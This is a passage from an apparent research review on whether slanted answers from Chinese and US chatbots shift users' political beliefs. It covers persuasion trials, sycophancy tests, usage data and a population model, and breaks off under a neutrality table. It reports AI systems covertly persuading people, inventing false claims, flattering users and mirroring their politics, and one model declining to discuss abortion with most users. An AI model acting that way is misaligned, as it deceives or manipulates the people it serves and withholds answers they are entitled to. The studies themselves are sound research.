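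Many of the claims were wrong. When told to give a lot of information, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* that a model that needs a huge number of facts will "run out of good ones" and start to use worse ones.

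But the false claims do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. This suggests that a slanted model doesn't need to lie to change people's minds. A long, accurate but selective account might work as well, and fact-checkers would find less to correct in it.

The result also suggests that some forms of Chinese censorship persuade poorly. A refusal contains no claims, and a slogan about core values contains very few. By this reasoning, a detailed answer that omits the main fact should change more minds than either. Colville and colleagues argue something similar about public opinion guidance, but neither they nor the persuasion researchers tested it on readers.

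Several of the 19 models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so the trial shows that Chinese models can persuade people too. It did not test whether they would push Beijing's views, because the researchers told each model which side to argue on British political issues.

#### Candidates and policies

The second large trial, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues in Nature, tested whether chatbots could influence voters. In the US part, described by Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, more than 2,300 people messaged a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. The conversations moved support for the candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. By comparison, political advertising probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

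The effects were much larger elsewhere. Smithsonian magazine reports shifts of about 10 points before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and roughly 10 to 14 points on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts. Americans had heard about Trump for years and had mostly made up their minds, while fewer had firm views on psychedelics. This fits the idea that people are easier to influence on subjects they know little about, although Canadians and Poles presumably knew their own candidates. Intense party loyalty in the United States may also help explain the difference.

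Vargiu and Nai note that, in several countries and with several models, the models made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-leaning candidates, even though the researchers had told all of them to stick to facts. A model can therefore treat two sides differently even when it has the same instructions for both.

Nature Asia points out that participants in the trial knew the AI would try to persuade them. That could have made them more wary than an ordinary user, or more willing to listen. In a later study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the models encouraged people to sign real British petitions and had instructions to hide that purpose. As the title indicates, the models influenced people's actions as well as their survey answers.

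Hewitt and colleagues, whose models were not instructed to persuade, describe the changes they found as modest compared with those in the trial by Hackenburg and colleagues. Outside an experiment, users also aren't asked to spend nine minutes on a political argument. The trials are better evidence about how developers' training choices could affect a model's persuasiveness than about ordinary use. Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by about 3 points in persuasiveness, apparently because OpenAI had trained them differently.

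### The experiment that is missing

No known experiment has had people read real answers from Chinese and US models on a subject that China censors, then asked them what they believed. The evidence for the most disputed claim about Chinese models, that their answers spread Beijing's view of the world to readers abroad, therefore comes from audits and from experiments on other subjects.

Researchers who audit models sometimes claim that a model's slant can affect users without testing whether it does. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* classed 6.8% of DeepSeek-R1's answers in simplified Chinese as propaganda, compared with 4.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, and almost none from either model in English. It describes this bias as "capable of shaping user attitudes over time", but it tested no users. In a passage quoted by Euronews (2026), Pan and Xu write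 that censorship "may shape users' access to information", which is a weaker claim than one about beliefs.

The closest substitute for an experiment on chatbots is *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), which showed real TikTok videos to more than 8,500 Americans to test whether pro-China influencers change opinions. It asked people how favourably they saw China and whether they wanted to sign an Amnesty International petition condemning the Chinese government over the Tiananmen killings. Participants counted as willing to act only if they said they wanted to sign and also clicked on the link. The same measures would suit an experiment on chatbots.

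Until someone runs such a study, the existing results allow only a rough guess. Framing in an accurate text can move opinions by somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3 standard deviations. A Chinese model's answer could have a larger effect, because many are far more slanted than GPT-4o's account of a strike. Qwen's description of reports of camps as "baseless speculation", for example, is a rejection of the whole subject. Many foreign readers also know too little about Xinjiang to notice what is missing.

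The effect could be smaller because many people already distrust the Chinese government and may discount an answer that sounds like it, especially if they know where the model comes from. Blunt slogans might even make them more critical of Beijing. These possibilities would have opposite effects, and the other experiments don't show which is stronger.

The effect of omission is even harder to estimate. In the experiments above, researchers changed how a text presented its subject or gave a model a side to argue, whereas censorship often removes the subject itself. A user who asks about Tiananmen and gets a refusal has read nothing that could change their opinion, but they miss what a better answer would have taught them. The loss is small if they quickly find the answer with a search engine, but if they give up, they may never learn that soldiers killed civilians.

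A useful experiment would therefore have to let people look elsewhere after a refusal and ask them separately about facts, judgements and attitudes. People might learn from a model that the army cleared the square but not that it fired on civilians. They might know that it fired but come to think it had good reason. Or their knowledge and judgement of 1989 might stay the same while they come to view today's Chinese government slightly more favourably.

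Such a study would be affordable. Detecting an effect as small as the one from GPT-4o's default summaries would take about 800 people per group by the formula above, or 2,400 in total for a Chinese model, a US model and a control group. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited more than thirty times that total.

The experiment would also need both Chinese and English readers. The censorship view predicts that people who use the Chinese model will end up closer to Beijing's account in either language. The supplier view predicts that some readers of the US model's Chinese answers will move that way too, since those answers are more favourable to China than the English ones. The modest-effects view predicts gaps in what people know but only small changes in how they feel about China. An experiment in English alone could not distinguish the first two predictions, and one that asked only about attitudes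 could miss the gaps in knowledge.

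## Whether users notice and resist

Many people outside China distrust its government, so they may discount what a Chinese chatbot tells them. If they do, slanted answers matter less than the audits suggest. Distrust protects users only if they know where a chatbot comes from, or notice its slant, and then give its arguments less weight. Many don't know they are using a Chinese model, because companies that build products on Qwen often don't say so. Researchers have therefore told people about a chatbot's origin or politics and measured whether it still changes their minds.

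### An American chatbot with a Chinese label

In *The persuasive power of large language models...*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 Americans debate a chatbot. Some read that it was "DiscoveryAI", from a new American company, and others that it was "ZhengheAI", from a new Chinese one. The researchers had invented both, and every participant debated GPT-4o.

Each participant rated their agreement with one of two statements, either that some government surveillance is necessary for national security or that social media makes people stupid. The scale ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 20, so nobody could choose 50. GPT-4o then argued against their view for three rounds, and they rated the statement again.

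The average rating rose from 25.4 to 35.8, with higher numbers closer to the chatbot's side. The label made no significant difference. The researchers had excluded 40 people who could not recall the chatbot's name or country, so the remaining participants hadn't simply missed the label.

The Chinese label did lower "human-like trust", a measure of how honest and concerned for its users a chatbot seems (d = 0.26). But people expected the chatbot labeled Chinese to be just as competent, and after the debate they rated the two about equally objective. They also argued with both in much the same way. Only 10 of their 1,209 messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin, and these were about as common under either label.

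The study was large enough to rule out a difference between the labels of more than about five points, half the total shift, but not a smaller one. The evidence that the label made no difference was also weaker for surveillance, the political topic, than for social media. The study had no comparison group that skipped the debate, so some of the ten-point shift may have come from people giving less extreme ratings the second time, although that would affect both labels alike.

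The choice of topics is a bigger limitation. The Chinese government gains nothing if an American decides that social media is harmless, so participants had little reason to suspect ZhengheAI's motives. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst note that a label might matter more if the chatbot argued for something that benefits its home country, such as China's position on Taiwan. GPT-4o was also polite throughout, and a label might matter more if the chatbot argued manipulatively. The researchers had also told GPT-4o to argue, whereas a real Chinese chatbot may slant an answer without appearing to argue.

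### Warnings that changed the result

A warning about political bias can weaken a chatbot's influence, but apparently only if it specifies whom the bias is against. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for US citizens. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1 and instructed to stay truthful, tried to talk them out of a belief they held in three rounds of conversation.

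Before the conversation, the researchers randomly gave each person one of four screens:

- a blank screen
- a general warning that AI systems can be biased despite their developers' efforts, and are "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth"
- a warning that ChatGPT's training text leaned towards the party the person opposed
- the same warning, plus true facts that tied OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party, and a photo of him with one of its leaders

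After the blank screen, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The general warning made no detectable difference. With the warning about training text the fall was 0.93 points, a 23% cut in persuasion. Adding Altman reduced it to 0.86 points:

(1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 = 28%

The true size of that cut is probably between 16% and 40%. The share of people who abandoned the belief completely also dropped, from 34.4% to 22.1%. The warning seemed to work on both Democrats and Republicans, and strong partisans did not react more than weak ones.

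People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, which suggests that they resisted by looking for objections. But ChatGPT was arguing for the economists' view, so the people who resisted kept more of their mistaken beliefs. A warning about Chinese models could likewise make users doubt accurate answers along with slanted ones.

The party warnings may have worked when the general warning and the Chinese label did not because they told people the direction of the bias, and so how to correct for it. Someone who hears only that AI can be biased doesn't know whether to move towards the chatbot's position or away from it. The Chinese label did not mention bias, and it came with a description that praised the model as being at "the forefront of technological achievement", which may have offset any suspicion. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst also suggest that Americans may feel more immediate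 hostility towards the other party than towards a distant rival country.

The two experiments may not conflict, because the label might have a modest effect that Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst missed. A 28% cut in the shift they measured would be about three points. By the sample-size formula used earlier, reliably detecting a difference that small would take nearly 600 people per group, and they had about 200.

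People often accept what a chatbot tells them even when they can see its political leaning. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information...*, asked 705 Americans to check political headlines with a left-leaning or right-leaning version of GPT-5.1. Each version searched only news outlets from its own side, and coloured badges showed each source's leaning.

Trust in false headlines fell by similar amounts whether or not people thought the chatbot shared their politics. The chatbot's politics mattered only for some true headlines, with trust rising less when a chatbot from the other side correctly confirmed a headline that also came from that side. People also changed their ratings when the chatbot was wrong or inconclusive. In the earlier experiments by Fisher and colleagues, people who recognised a chatbot's slant were also not measurably less influenced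 by it. Noticing a slant seems to protect people much less than critics of the censorship view might hope, at least when nobody explains whom the slant works against.

### When the model gives way

All these experiments fixed the chatbot's position in advance. In ordinary use, a model often adapts its answer to what the user seems to believe (researchers call this sycophancy), so the user has less to resist.

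Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, whose tests of loaded terms showed some models switching sides, also tested what happens when users reveal more about themselves. They covered ten political topics, such as immigration and abortion, across the United States, Britain and Australia. In one test, the question contained an assumption from one side of the debate. For example, a question about immigration might mention either pressure on public services or economic growth. The ten models' answers to the two versions differed by an average of 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for loaded terms. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since a model should respond to the point a user raises.

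In another test, researchers kept the question the same but added a short description of the user. Every model they could compare gave more liberal answers to self-described liberals than to self-described conservatives. The gap ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference.

Models also detect political views that users never state. In *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had a DeepSeek model play five characters, from a right-wing populist to a left-wing activist. The characters argued with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines without naming their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the character's starting view in 60% to 90% of conversations.

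That range overstates the problem, because some of the characters held well-supported views. A chatbot that agrees with a liberal that US elections are secure may just be right. Better evidence comes from the factual questions the researchers asked at the end of each conversation, such as whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT gave a clear "no" to more than 85% of the liberal and centrist characters but to only about 60–70% of the right-wing populists. With the populists, it more often acknowledged "concerns" before saying investigators had found no evidence. Grok showed a smaller gap in the same direction.

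Both chatbots held firm on other facts. Whoever was asking, ChatGPT practically always rejected the claim that vaccines do more harm than good, and Grok nearly always did. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that models give way when a hedged answer is still defensible, and do so less when hedging would look like medical misinformation.

The characters stated their opinions more clearly and consistently than most people do, so the researchers regard their results as an upper limit. They also scored the user's and ChatGPT's vocabulary in 7,674 real political conversations from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT logs. Scores ran from −1 (only liberal terms, such as "undocumented worker") to +1 (only conservative terms, such as "illegal immigrant"). For each one-point rise in the user's score, ChatGPT's rose by 0.32. Users at opposite ends of the scale are two points apart, so ChatGPT's scores with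 them would differ by about 0.64. Repeating someone's term is a mild form of agreement, though, and an analysis of existing logs can't prove that the user's wording caused the model's.

Features that remember users could make this more common. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tested ChatGPT by putting political opinions into its memory and custom instructions, then asking it about other subjects. The answers changed to suit the politics those opinions implied. TUN's *Personalized AI Chatbots Risk Becoming Yes-Men* reports on a study of people's real chat histories, in which models mirrored users' political views only when the history revealed something about those views. When the models guessed users' politics from their histories, users said the guesses were right about half the time. Some people may therefore get answers tailored to views they don't hold.

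Not every model adapts to both liberals and conservatives. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested models with scripted users who differed only in their politics. Grok adapted to conservatives on abortion but gave liberals centrist answers. It also adapted on gun control, which the users had not mentioned. An older version of Grok had adapted to liberals as well. Claude declined to discuss abortion with most users and did not adapt to the conservatives it did answer. A model that agrees with only one side is itself slanted, even if each conservative user sees only a sympathetic reply.

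Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six leading models standard political questionnaires and varied who was supposedly asking. They conclude that audits using these questionnaires partly measure how a model adapts to the person it takes the auditor to be. Some of the left-liberal lean that audits find in US models may therefore come from models adapting their answers to a presumed researcher, and other users may see less of it.

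However, the models only partly mirror their users' views. Hvylya's *Grok Nudges Right, GPT Nudges Left* describes a Financial Times analysis that tested chatbots against tens of thousands of people's answers to political questions. Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. Models that only repeated users' views would not pull people of different politics towards the same position.

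### Chinese models and mistaken users

The largest test of Chinese models used ordinary facts. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models...*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) took 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese searches, on subjects such as health and technology. They tested Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao, which is made by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, on these questions in Chinese. The models could answer only "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

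The researchers asked each question on its own, then again with a sentence such as "I think the answer is No. What do you think?" In a third version, they also told the model not to go along with the user unless the facts supported it. The table shows the share of wrong answers when the user's stated belief was false. "Reasoning" means the model worked through the question before answering.

| Model | Reasoning | No belief stated | User states a false belief | False belief, plus instruction not to go along |
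|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Off | 20.6% | 26.8% | 26.0% |
| Qwen | On | 29.3% | 41.4% | 33.5% |
| DeepSeek | Off | 21.0% | 22.1% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek | On | 19.9% | 26.9% | 22.8% |
| Doubao | Off | 12.5% | 21.6% | 12.3% |
| Doubao | On | 21.1% | 31.1% | 31.5% |

A user's false belief raised the error rate in every row, by 1 to 12 percentage points. The models were most likely to adopt the user's wrong answer when they had been unsure. With reasoning on, Qwen switched to the user's wrong answer on 56% of the questions it had previously called uncertain. Reasoning did not reliably help, and Qwen made more errors with it even when the user expressed no belief.

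The instruction not to go along with the user reduced errors in five of the six rows, but not always by restoring the right answer. Qwen became more accurate, while DeepSeek and Doubao became more hesitant and more often changed a correct first answer to "uncertain". In those cases, a user with a false belief about a medicine would hear neither confirmation of it nor the correct answer.

Liu, Li and colleagues tested no US models, so their results don't show that Chinese models are more sycophantic. The results also don't show whether Qwen would give way on a subject such as Tiananmen, where its developer has strong reasons to keep its answers fixed.

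### What agreement does to users

The sycophancy studies described so far measured only the models' answers. Evidence that a chatbot's agreement affects users comes mainly from experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues on personal disputes, published in Science. Particle.news' *Science Study Finds Popular AI Chatbots Over‑Validate Users, Shaping Behavior* reports that 11 chatbots, including ones from Alibaba and DeepSeek, sided with users about 49% more often than people did. If people approved of a user's actions in 40 of 100 cases, the chatbots would approve in about 60.

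In experiments with more than 2,400 participants, agreeable replies from a chatbot made people more certain that they were right, less willing to apologise and more likely to want to use the chatbot again. This last effect gives companies a commercial reason to keep their models agreeable. The experiments were about personal conflicts, which differ from political questions such as Taiwan, but the increase in certainty could plausibly carry over to politics.

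Survey evidence supports the same conclusion. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes a survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. Respondents were nearly three times as likely to say that social media had made them doubt their beliefs as to say that AI had. Yet 77% wanted AI to do more to offer other viewpoints and corrections. This evidence is weaker because people are poor judges of what has influenced them, and because those who already feel certain may use chatbots more.

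If a model mirrors its users, its maker's outlook spreads less, but disagreements between users last longer. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that a model's default position on a 100-point scale is *s* and a user's is *u*. Mirroring moves the answer a share *m* of the way towards the user, and reading it moves the user a share *k* of the way towards the answer. The user's opinion then changes by

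k × (1 − m) × (s − u)

If the model's default position is 60, two users start at 20 and 80, and *k* is 0.2, then without mirroring the users move to 28 and 76. Their average rises by 2 points towards the model's position, and the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 48. If the model moves halfway towards each user's position (m = 0.5), the users move to 24 and 78. Their average rises by 1 point, and the gap shrinks to 54.

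The formula leaves out how certain users are. The two users might barely change position but become surer of it, as participants did in experiments by Cheng and colleagues. They would also have less reason to argue back. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants resisted when they thought the chatbot was biased against their side, and a chatbot that agrees with its user doesn't seem biased in that way.

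A Chinese model that mirrors its users would repeat Beijing's account less to those who doubt it and confirm it for those who already believe it. But mirroring may be weakest on the subjects where Chinese models are most slanted. In tests by Alali and colleagues, DeepSeek usually kept to Beijing's position even when the prompt argued against it. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used ten topics, none of them about China. Researchers could test for mirroring on these subjects by giving Qwen and DeepSeek the same questions about Taiwan and Xinjiang from users who state opposite views.

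## How far the influence reaches and how long it lasts

Most experiments on slanted answers lasted minutes and measured opinions in the same sitting. Whether small shifts in opinion matter to a whole country depends on how many people read slanted answers, how often they read them and how quickly the effect fades. There is plenty of data on how much work Chinese models do, but much less on how many people read what they write.

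### Downloads

Alibaba's Qwen leads the download counts by a wide margin. Hugging Face recorded about 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models in 2026 up to mid-August, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) by CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body. Alibaba's own figure is more than 3 billion. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) presents this as a six-month total, but CCPIT describes it as the total to date across all platforms, which fits Hugging Face's count better.

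*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open-weight language models from all countries. By March 2026, Chinese models had been downloaded 1.15 billion times, compared with 723 million for US models. Chinese models had taken the lead only in summer 2025.

Download counts don't show how many people use a model. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, so a company's software can add to the total each time it fetches the same model for an automatic test. Many of the models are also too small to hold much of a conversation. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, and that developers use models of about this size for jobs such as search and sorting documents. But the count can also be too low, because a company that downloads Qwen once and runs it for a million customers adds only one to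 the total.

### Traffic on developer platforms

The best public data on traffic come from OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many firms' models through a single connection. It handled 210 trillion tokens of text in the week to 22 November 2026. Six Chinese models in its top nine accounted for 111 trillion (53%) and three US models for 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The full Chinese share must be higher, since these figures exclude models below ninth place. Among open-weight models, seven Chinese developers accounted for 83% of tokens, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the platform's annual review.

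These shares cover only OpenRouter, and Yicai Global points out that its data leave out consumer apps, websites and the connections that AI companies sell directly, so most use of ChatGPT does not appear in them. The estimate cited by the House Committee on Homeland Security, that Chinese models' share of the world's AI workloads rose from 1% to 30%, may have the same limitation, because *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports very similar figures for OpenRouter alone. Chinese open-weight models had as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, with an average of 13% over the year.

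People read very little of the text that models process through OpenRouter. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* sorts customers' accounts by how they are used. In November, agents, which are programs that call a model many times to finish a task, accounted for 79% of tokens but only 21% of requests. An agent usually sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step, so the average agent request in October contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for requests that seemed to come from a person. Models wrote only about 1% of the agents' tokens, and the rest were input.

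Much of this work is programming, which grew from 11% of OpenRouter's tokens to more than half during 2025 (Gülen, 2026, *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*). Chinese models do so much of it partly because of their price. Fortune (2026) reports that they cost 60% to 90% less than the leading US models, which saves a lot of money when a program sends the same files to a model hundreds of times.

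Closed models, such as Claude and GPT, still take nearly three quarters of what customers spend on OpenRouter. In the platform's largest category of software work, Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of spending and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro took 10.1%, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026) ("China's large language models extend their lead in API use"), published on a Chinese state news portal.

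Coding requests offer few openings for political slant. Role-play was the largest use of Chinese open-weight models in the 2025 study by Aubakirova and colleagues, and people do read it, but fantasy stories seldom involve political topics such as Xinjiang.

### Chinese models inside other products

The platform data also miss companies that build products on modified versions of Qwen, often without disclosing it. If such a company runs the model on rented servers, its customers' questions never pass through OpenRouter or Alibaba.

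There are many such adaptations, although nobody knows how many people use them. Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day, in an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research. Most of them probably have few users, since about half of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads. But businesses seem willing to use Chinese models. Colville and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 292 European AI users, including developers and companies, in which 87% said they would.

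This hidden use is the strongest reason to think the platform data understate exposure. It matters most in products that answer general questions, such as a school's study assistant or a newspaper's chatbot.

### How often people ask about politics

Surveys show how many people ask chatbots political questions, but usually not how often. Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 people in Britain and found that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot around the 2024 general election for political information relevant to their voting choice. That is more than the 8% in Pew's survey of Americans, though the questions differed.

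Records of what people type are more reliable than memory, but the large published studies do not separate out politics. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), based on OpenAI's data, classed about a quarter of messages as requests for information and only about 4% as programming. ChatGPT's users therefore resemble the reading public much more than OpenRouter's customers do. But requests for information can include questions about both elections and recipes, and Aubakirova and colleagues put factual questions about the news into a general knowledge category.

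Questions about China's politics or history must be a small part of what people ask AI models. Waight and colleagues found such questions in WildChat, but its users volunteered their conversations and may not be typical. No AI company is known to have published how often its users ask about Taiwan, Xinjiang or 1989.

### What remains after a month

Hackenburg and colleagues questioned some participants in their persuasion trial again a month later. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect on participants' views remained.

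Other effects have lasted longer. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. The model gave them evidence against the theory. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the researchers found no sign that the effect had faded after two months.

The difference may come from what people took from the conversation. Someone who learns why a particular claim about the moon landings is false can remember the reason, and probably won't hear the claim defended the next day. But someone whose view on taxes a chatbot has changed will soon hear opposing arguments. If so, a false belief about an obscure event in Xinjiang might last longer than a change of mind on a subject in the daily news.

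Neither trial measured how long an ordinary slanted answer affects people. The models in both trials were instructed to change minds, and their effects were large enough to measure even after they had partly faded. Measuring a partly faded effect from GPT-4o's history summaries would require far more people. If 40% of the original effect (Cohen's d = 0.14) remained, d would be 0.056, and detecting it would take about 5,000 people per group by the formula used earlier.

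### Evidence from older media

Studies of newspapers, videos and internet access have followed people for longer or tested messages that favour Beijing. But each of these sources differs from a chatbot in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller.

#### A Beijing-backed newspaper in Taiwan

The China Times is a Taiwanese media group whose owner, Tsai Eng-meng, has large businesses in mainland China and has said he bought it to promote views friendly to Beijing. *How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters* (Kao, 2026) reports an experiment conducted before Taiwan's general election of January 2020. Kao rewarded some voters for reading the group's live political news on a special website, while a comparison group read its entertainment news. Kao sent daily reminders, tracked participants' browsing and surveyed them before and after.

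The newspaper strongly favoured Han Kuo-yu, the presidential candidate Beijing preferred. After two weeks, 15.9% of participants who had not intended to vote for Han had shifted measurably towards him. Most of the effect came from people with no party loyalty, who were about 40% of the electorate, and from people already friendly to Beijing. Reading the newspaper also improved attitudes to the Chinese government on average, but there were signs that it made people who already disliked that government more hostile. Han lost the election by 38.6% to 57.1%.

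This is the best evidence that pro-Beijing material can change political choices during a real campaign, when people can easily find other views. But the newspaper showed participants favourable stories about Han every day without their asking, whereas a chatbot's slant appears only when the user raises a subject that triggers it. Kao also rewarded people for continuing to read, and few chatbot users would ask about one candidate daily for two weeks. However, many Taiwanese know the newspaper's reputation, while someone using a renamed version of Qwen may have no reason to be suspicious.

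#### Pro-China videos on TikTok

The Americans in *Foreign influencer operations* used a copy of the TikTok app for at least four minutes. Some saw videos from Chinese state media, and others saw videos from pro-China influencers, who had large followings and no open link to the Chinese government. The comparison group saw videos unrelated to China or politics. Most participants could skip videos.

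The influencers improved people's views of China and of its culture, economy and political system, while state media worsened them. The researchers had expected both to help China's image. The most effective videos generally presented the Chinese economy as advanced, and a chatbot could give a true and flattering answer on that subject.

If the same holds for chatbots, a recited Party slogan could harm Beijing's image, while a friendly, selective answer could improve it. However, a video viewer sees a person who seems to speak from experience. A chatbot's plain text lacks that appeal, though it may seem more impartial. The researchers also told participants beforehand that they might see Chinese government content, which could have made the state videos easier to reject. The survey came right after the videos, so it didn't measure how long any effect lasted.

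Reach was also limited. The researchers found 204 pro-China influencers among more than 23,000 accounts that had used the tag "#China", and these influencers' videos seldom appeared in users' feeds.

#### Uncensored internet for students in Beijing

For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Chen and Yang gave university students in Beijing free software that let them reach blocked websites. They followed about 1,800 students over 18 months. Access alone had almost no effect on what students knew about politics. Nearly half never used the software, and those who did spent hardly any time on foreign news sites.

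Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news by paying them for correct answers to quizzes about it. These students kept reading after the payments stopped. They came to know more about censored events, trusted the Chinese government less and were more pessimistic about China's economy. These changes lasted to the end of the study. The students passed on only a little of what they had learned to their roommates.

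The experiment removed censorship, whereas a Chinese chatbot used abroad would add some. A person in Paris who gets an evasive answer can check it in seconds, without special software. But the students' behaviour suggests that many people won't look for information they don't know is missing. A chatbot could make them even less likely to look, because a fluent answer seems complete, while people who reach a blocked page can tell that something is being withheld.

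### From one answer to a population

A simple calculation can combine reach, effect and duration. Suppose that a share *u* of adults gets news from AI, and that a share *q* of those people reads one slanted answer on a particular subject each month. Each answer moves its reader by *e* points on a 100-point scale, and a share *r* of any shift remains a month later. The new answers move the population's average by u × q × e every month. What is left of earlier months' shifts adds to this, in the proportions r, r², r³ and so on, so the average settles at

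shift = u × q × e / (1 − r)

For *u*, take 10%, the share of people in the Reuters Institute's survey who use chatbots for news each week. For *e*, take 2.5 points, which is what GPT-4o's default history summaries produced (a tenth of a point on a scale four points wide). For *r*, take 40%, from the trial by Hackenburg and colleagues. There is no good figure for *q*, so 10% is a guess. The result is

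0.10 × 0.10 × 2.5 / (1 − 0.4) = 0.04 points

No opinion poll could detect that. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Starting value | New value | Population shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All as above | – | – | 0.04 |
| Adults who get news from AI | 10% | 60%, as for US readers of AI search summaries | 0.25 |
| Those who read a slanted answer on the subject each month | 10% | 1% | 0.004 |
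| Those who read a slanted answer on the subject each month | 10% | 100% | 0.42 |
| Effect of one answer | 2.5 points | 9.4 points, as for models told to persuade | 0.16 |
| Effect left after a month | 40% | None | 0.025 |
| Effect left after a month | 40% | All | 0.30 after a year |

The overall shift in opinion depends most on the share of people who read a slanted answer on the subject. The shift would be a hundred times larger if that share were 100% rather than 1%, and existing data hardly narrow that range. The size of the effect on each reader, which researchers have studied most, makes less difference. The share would be even smaller for slant found only in Chinese models, because most people outside China who get news from chatbots probably use US ones.

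A tiny average change can also hide larger changes in a few people. If the same 1% of adults read a slanted answer every month, their views would settle about 4.2 points from where they would otherwise have been, and other people's views would not change. That 1% might include journalists or students writing about China, who pass on what they read.

Under the formula, the tenth slanted answer moves someone as much as the first. This is unlikely, because people run out of new arguments to hear and may start to notice the slant. The formula also leaves out other sources, which might reinforce the effect or undo it.

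### Accumulation or cancellation

One reason to expect influence to accumulate is that a model gives similarly slanted answers to millions of people for as long as it remains in use, whereas an advertising campaign ends. Repetition also offsets forgetting. If each answer had the same effect as the first, with 40% of each shift surviving a month, monthly answers would make the long-run effect only two thirds larger than that of a single answer, but weekly answers would make it about five times as large. People may also copy a model's wording into reports and web pages, where other people read it and later models learn from it.

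Friends, newspapers and rival chatbots may offset a model's influence on its users. But even if opposing influences cancel out on average, they could increase disagreement. If one model moves half of a population two points towards Beijing and another moves the other half two points away, the average stays the same, but the gap between the two groups could grow by four points.

Other sources cancel a slant only if they contradict it and people consult them. Kao considered whether Taiwan's many competing outlets would dilute the newspaper's influence, and still found an effect. The students in Chen and Yang's study had access to the other side for months and mostly ignored it. Other sources seem likely to cancel the slant for someone who asks in English about Tiananmen, because the first page of search results will contradict an evasive answer. They are less likely to do so for someone who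 asks in Chinese, since US models also lean towards Beijing in that language, or for someone who asks about a local scandal that few foreign journalists covered.

Users' existing opinions also affect how much a model can influence them. Kao expects pro-Beijing messages to become less persuasive where views of China have worsened, and to work better in regions such as Latin America and Africa. Colville and colleagues report that Beijing is also offering AI to governments in Africa, South-East Asia and Central Asia. But nearly all the experiments on chatbots and persuasion took place in North America and Europe, where distrust of China is common and people have many other sources of information, so their results may understate how much a Chinese model could change opinions elsewhere.

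## Whether a model can be neutral

Any answer to a political question leaves out most of the relevant facts. Suppose a user asks what share of the public budget should go to schools, and the chatbot tries to avoid taking a side by replying that schools currently get 30%. Some readers will take that to mean 30% is about right. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) use a similar example in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because a moderate view is still a view, and that silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Models also learn from text and ratings by people who have political opinions. Because a model's output varies by chance, a model that is balanced on average can still give a particular user a slanted answer.

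The researchers also argue that neutrality can be a matter of degree, as the philosopher Joseph Raz wrote, so a developer can get closer to it without ever reaching it. This seems right. An answer that denies the Xinjiang camps existed is far more slanted than one that sets out the evidence along with Beijing's objections, even though both select facts. The harder problem is that people disagree about what a neutral answer would look like.

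### Five standards for one question

The table shows how a chatbot might answer "Is Taiwan part of China?" under five standards of neutrality.

| Standard | Answer |
|---|---|
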